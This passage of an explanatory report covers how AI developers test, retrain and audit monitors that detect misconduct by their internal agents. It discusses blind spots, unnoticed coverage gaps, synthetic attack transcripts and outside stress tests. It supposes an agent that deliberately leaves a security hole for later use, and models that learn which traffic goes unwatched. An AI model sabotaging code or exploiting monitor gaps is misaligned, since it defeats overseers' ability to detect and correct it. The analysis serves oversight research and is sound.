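Reviewing only flagged transcripts can make the detector less sensitive. Reviewers can change a "misbehavior" label to "benign", but they never see misconduct that the detector labeled "benign". Retraining on their corrections reduces false alarms, but each correction may also lower the scores of similar transcripts that do record misconduct. Reviewers should therefore also check some of the transcripts that the detector passed.

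### Tests before a new version goes live

Every retrained detector is a new classifier, so the developer should test it against the old one before replacing it, comparing the two on each kind of misconduct separately. Even a small set of examples can reveal a large change. If the old version catches five staged examples of one kind and the new version now misses half of all such cases, the new version has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the five.

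However, testing many kinds separately makes a sound detector more likely to fail at least one test. If each of 100 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a sound detector, at least one will almost certainly fail it. The developer would have to investigate or repeat the failed tests, and would keep using the old detector in the meantime.

Real incidents are valuable test cases but cover only known failures. Anthropic tested its monitors on its earlier incidents and found that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding products would have stopped two of the three main ones, while a separate set of cyber classifiers would have stopped all three. The company says its pre-release tests now cover these incidents, but it had not anticipated them.

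Developers therefore also use synthetic transcripts that show what a misaligned model might do. GovAI examined how OpenAI and Anthropic use them to evaluate offline monitoring of their internal agents. Both companies check whether a monitor flags the transcripts, but neither had published enough for outsiders to judge how well the whole process works.

Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the attack transcripts reach a human reviewer after later filters. The difference could be large. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the next filter keeps 70% of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of what reaches them, the whole process catches only about 50% of attacks.

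OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported as suspicious. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI also said that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level during five months of monitoring, which covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions. This could be because no serious misconduct occurred or because the monitor failed to detect it.

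GovAI recommends that companies publish what share of each type of traffic they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach reviewers, how many of those they escalate, and how long detection takes. Coverage can fail unnoticed; *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report, mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Publishing coverage figures could conflict with secrecy, because later models may learn from them which traffic nobody watches, though overall detection rates reveal much less.

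GovAI also says that synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, or the detection rates mean little. This may be the hardest recommendation to follow. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the synthetic transcripts used. The paper also notes that a low miss rate on easy tests proves little, and that developers can dismiss a high miss rate on very demanding tests as unrealistic.

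Detectors meant to recognize deliberate misconduct are even harder to evaluate. If a detector looks for a specific result, such as a disabled security control, testers can check whether the staged action produced it, but they have no similar check for intent. Suppose an agent leaves a security hole in some code and writes in its reasoning that the hole will be useful later. Nearly everyone would call that deliberate. Without the remark, the same code could be an honest mistake, and a detector that passes it has not clearly failed. Removing such remarks makes the test harder, but it also makes the correct labels less certain.

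Testers could use only cases that a panel of experts agrees on, but this is expensive and excludes the subtle cases. It is usually more practical to test whether the detector catches dangerous actions, whatever the agent intended.

Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. METR reports that three-week stress tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 both uncovered new vulnerabilities.

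### Refining the detector or leaving it fixed

If refining the detector requires all these safeguards, a developer might prefer never to retrain it. A fixed detector cannot learn anything false from the pool, but it becomes outdated.

A rough calculation shows how likely a blind spot would have to be to cancel the benefit of refinement. Suppose refinement reduces the share of harm that the detector misses from 4% to 0.3%, as in Piet and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, but has a probability $q$ of creating a blind spot that covers a share $s$ of all harm. Refinement then reduces the expected harm as long as

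$$q\,s < 0.037.$$

If the blind spot covered 10% of the harm, refinement would be worthwhile as long as the probability was below 37%. If it covered half of the harm, because it hid the most dangerous misconduct, the probability would have to be below about 7%. Nobody has measured $q$ for a detector that learns from a monitored model's outputs. The 4% and 0.3% come from jailbreaks that people wrote, and the benefit of refinement could differ for misconduct by agents.

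Keeping the detector fixed doesn't fully protect it from the model's influence. Selection can still shift misconduct toward the detector's weaknesses, and those weaknesses remain without retraining.

A developer can also update the detector using staged attacks instead of unlabeled outputs. In an exercise by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a monitor built without examples of the staged attacks missed up to 67% of them. After two rounds of updates, the best monitor missed at most 6%. The labels in such an exercise are trustworthy because the testers know which transcripts contain attacks. The main weakness of this approach is that it covers only attacks that somebody thought to stage.

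A developer can use different methods for different kinds of misconduct. Refining the detector on unlabeled outputs suits common, minor misconduct, where audits can find errors with reasonable effort. For rare and severe misconduct, audits are too slow and a blind spot in the detector would do the most damage, so it makes more sense to retrain only on staged attacks and confirmed incidents.
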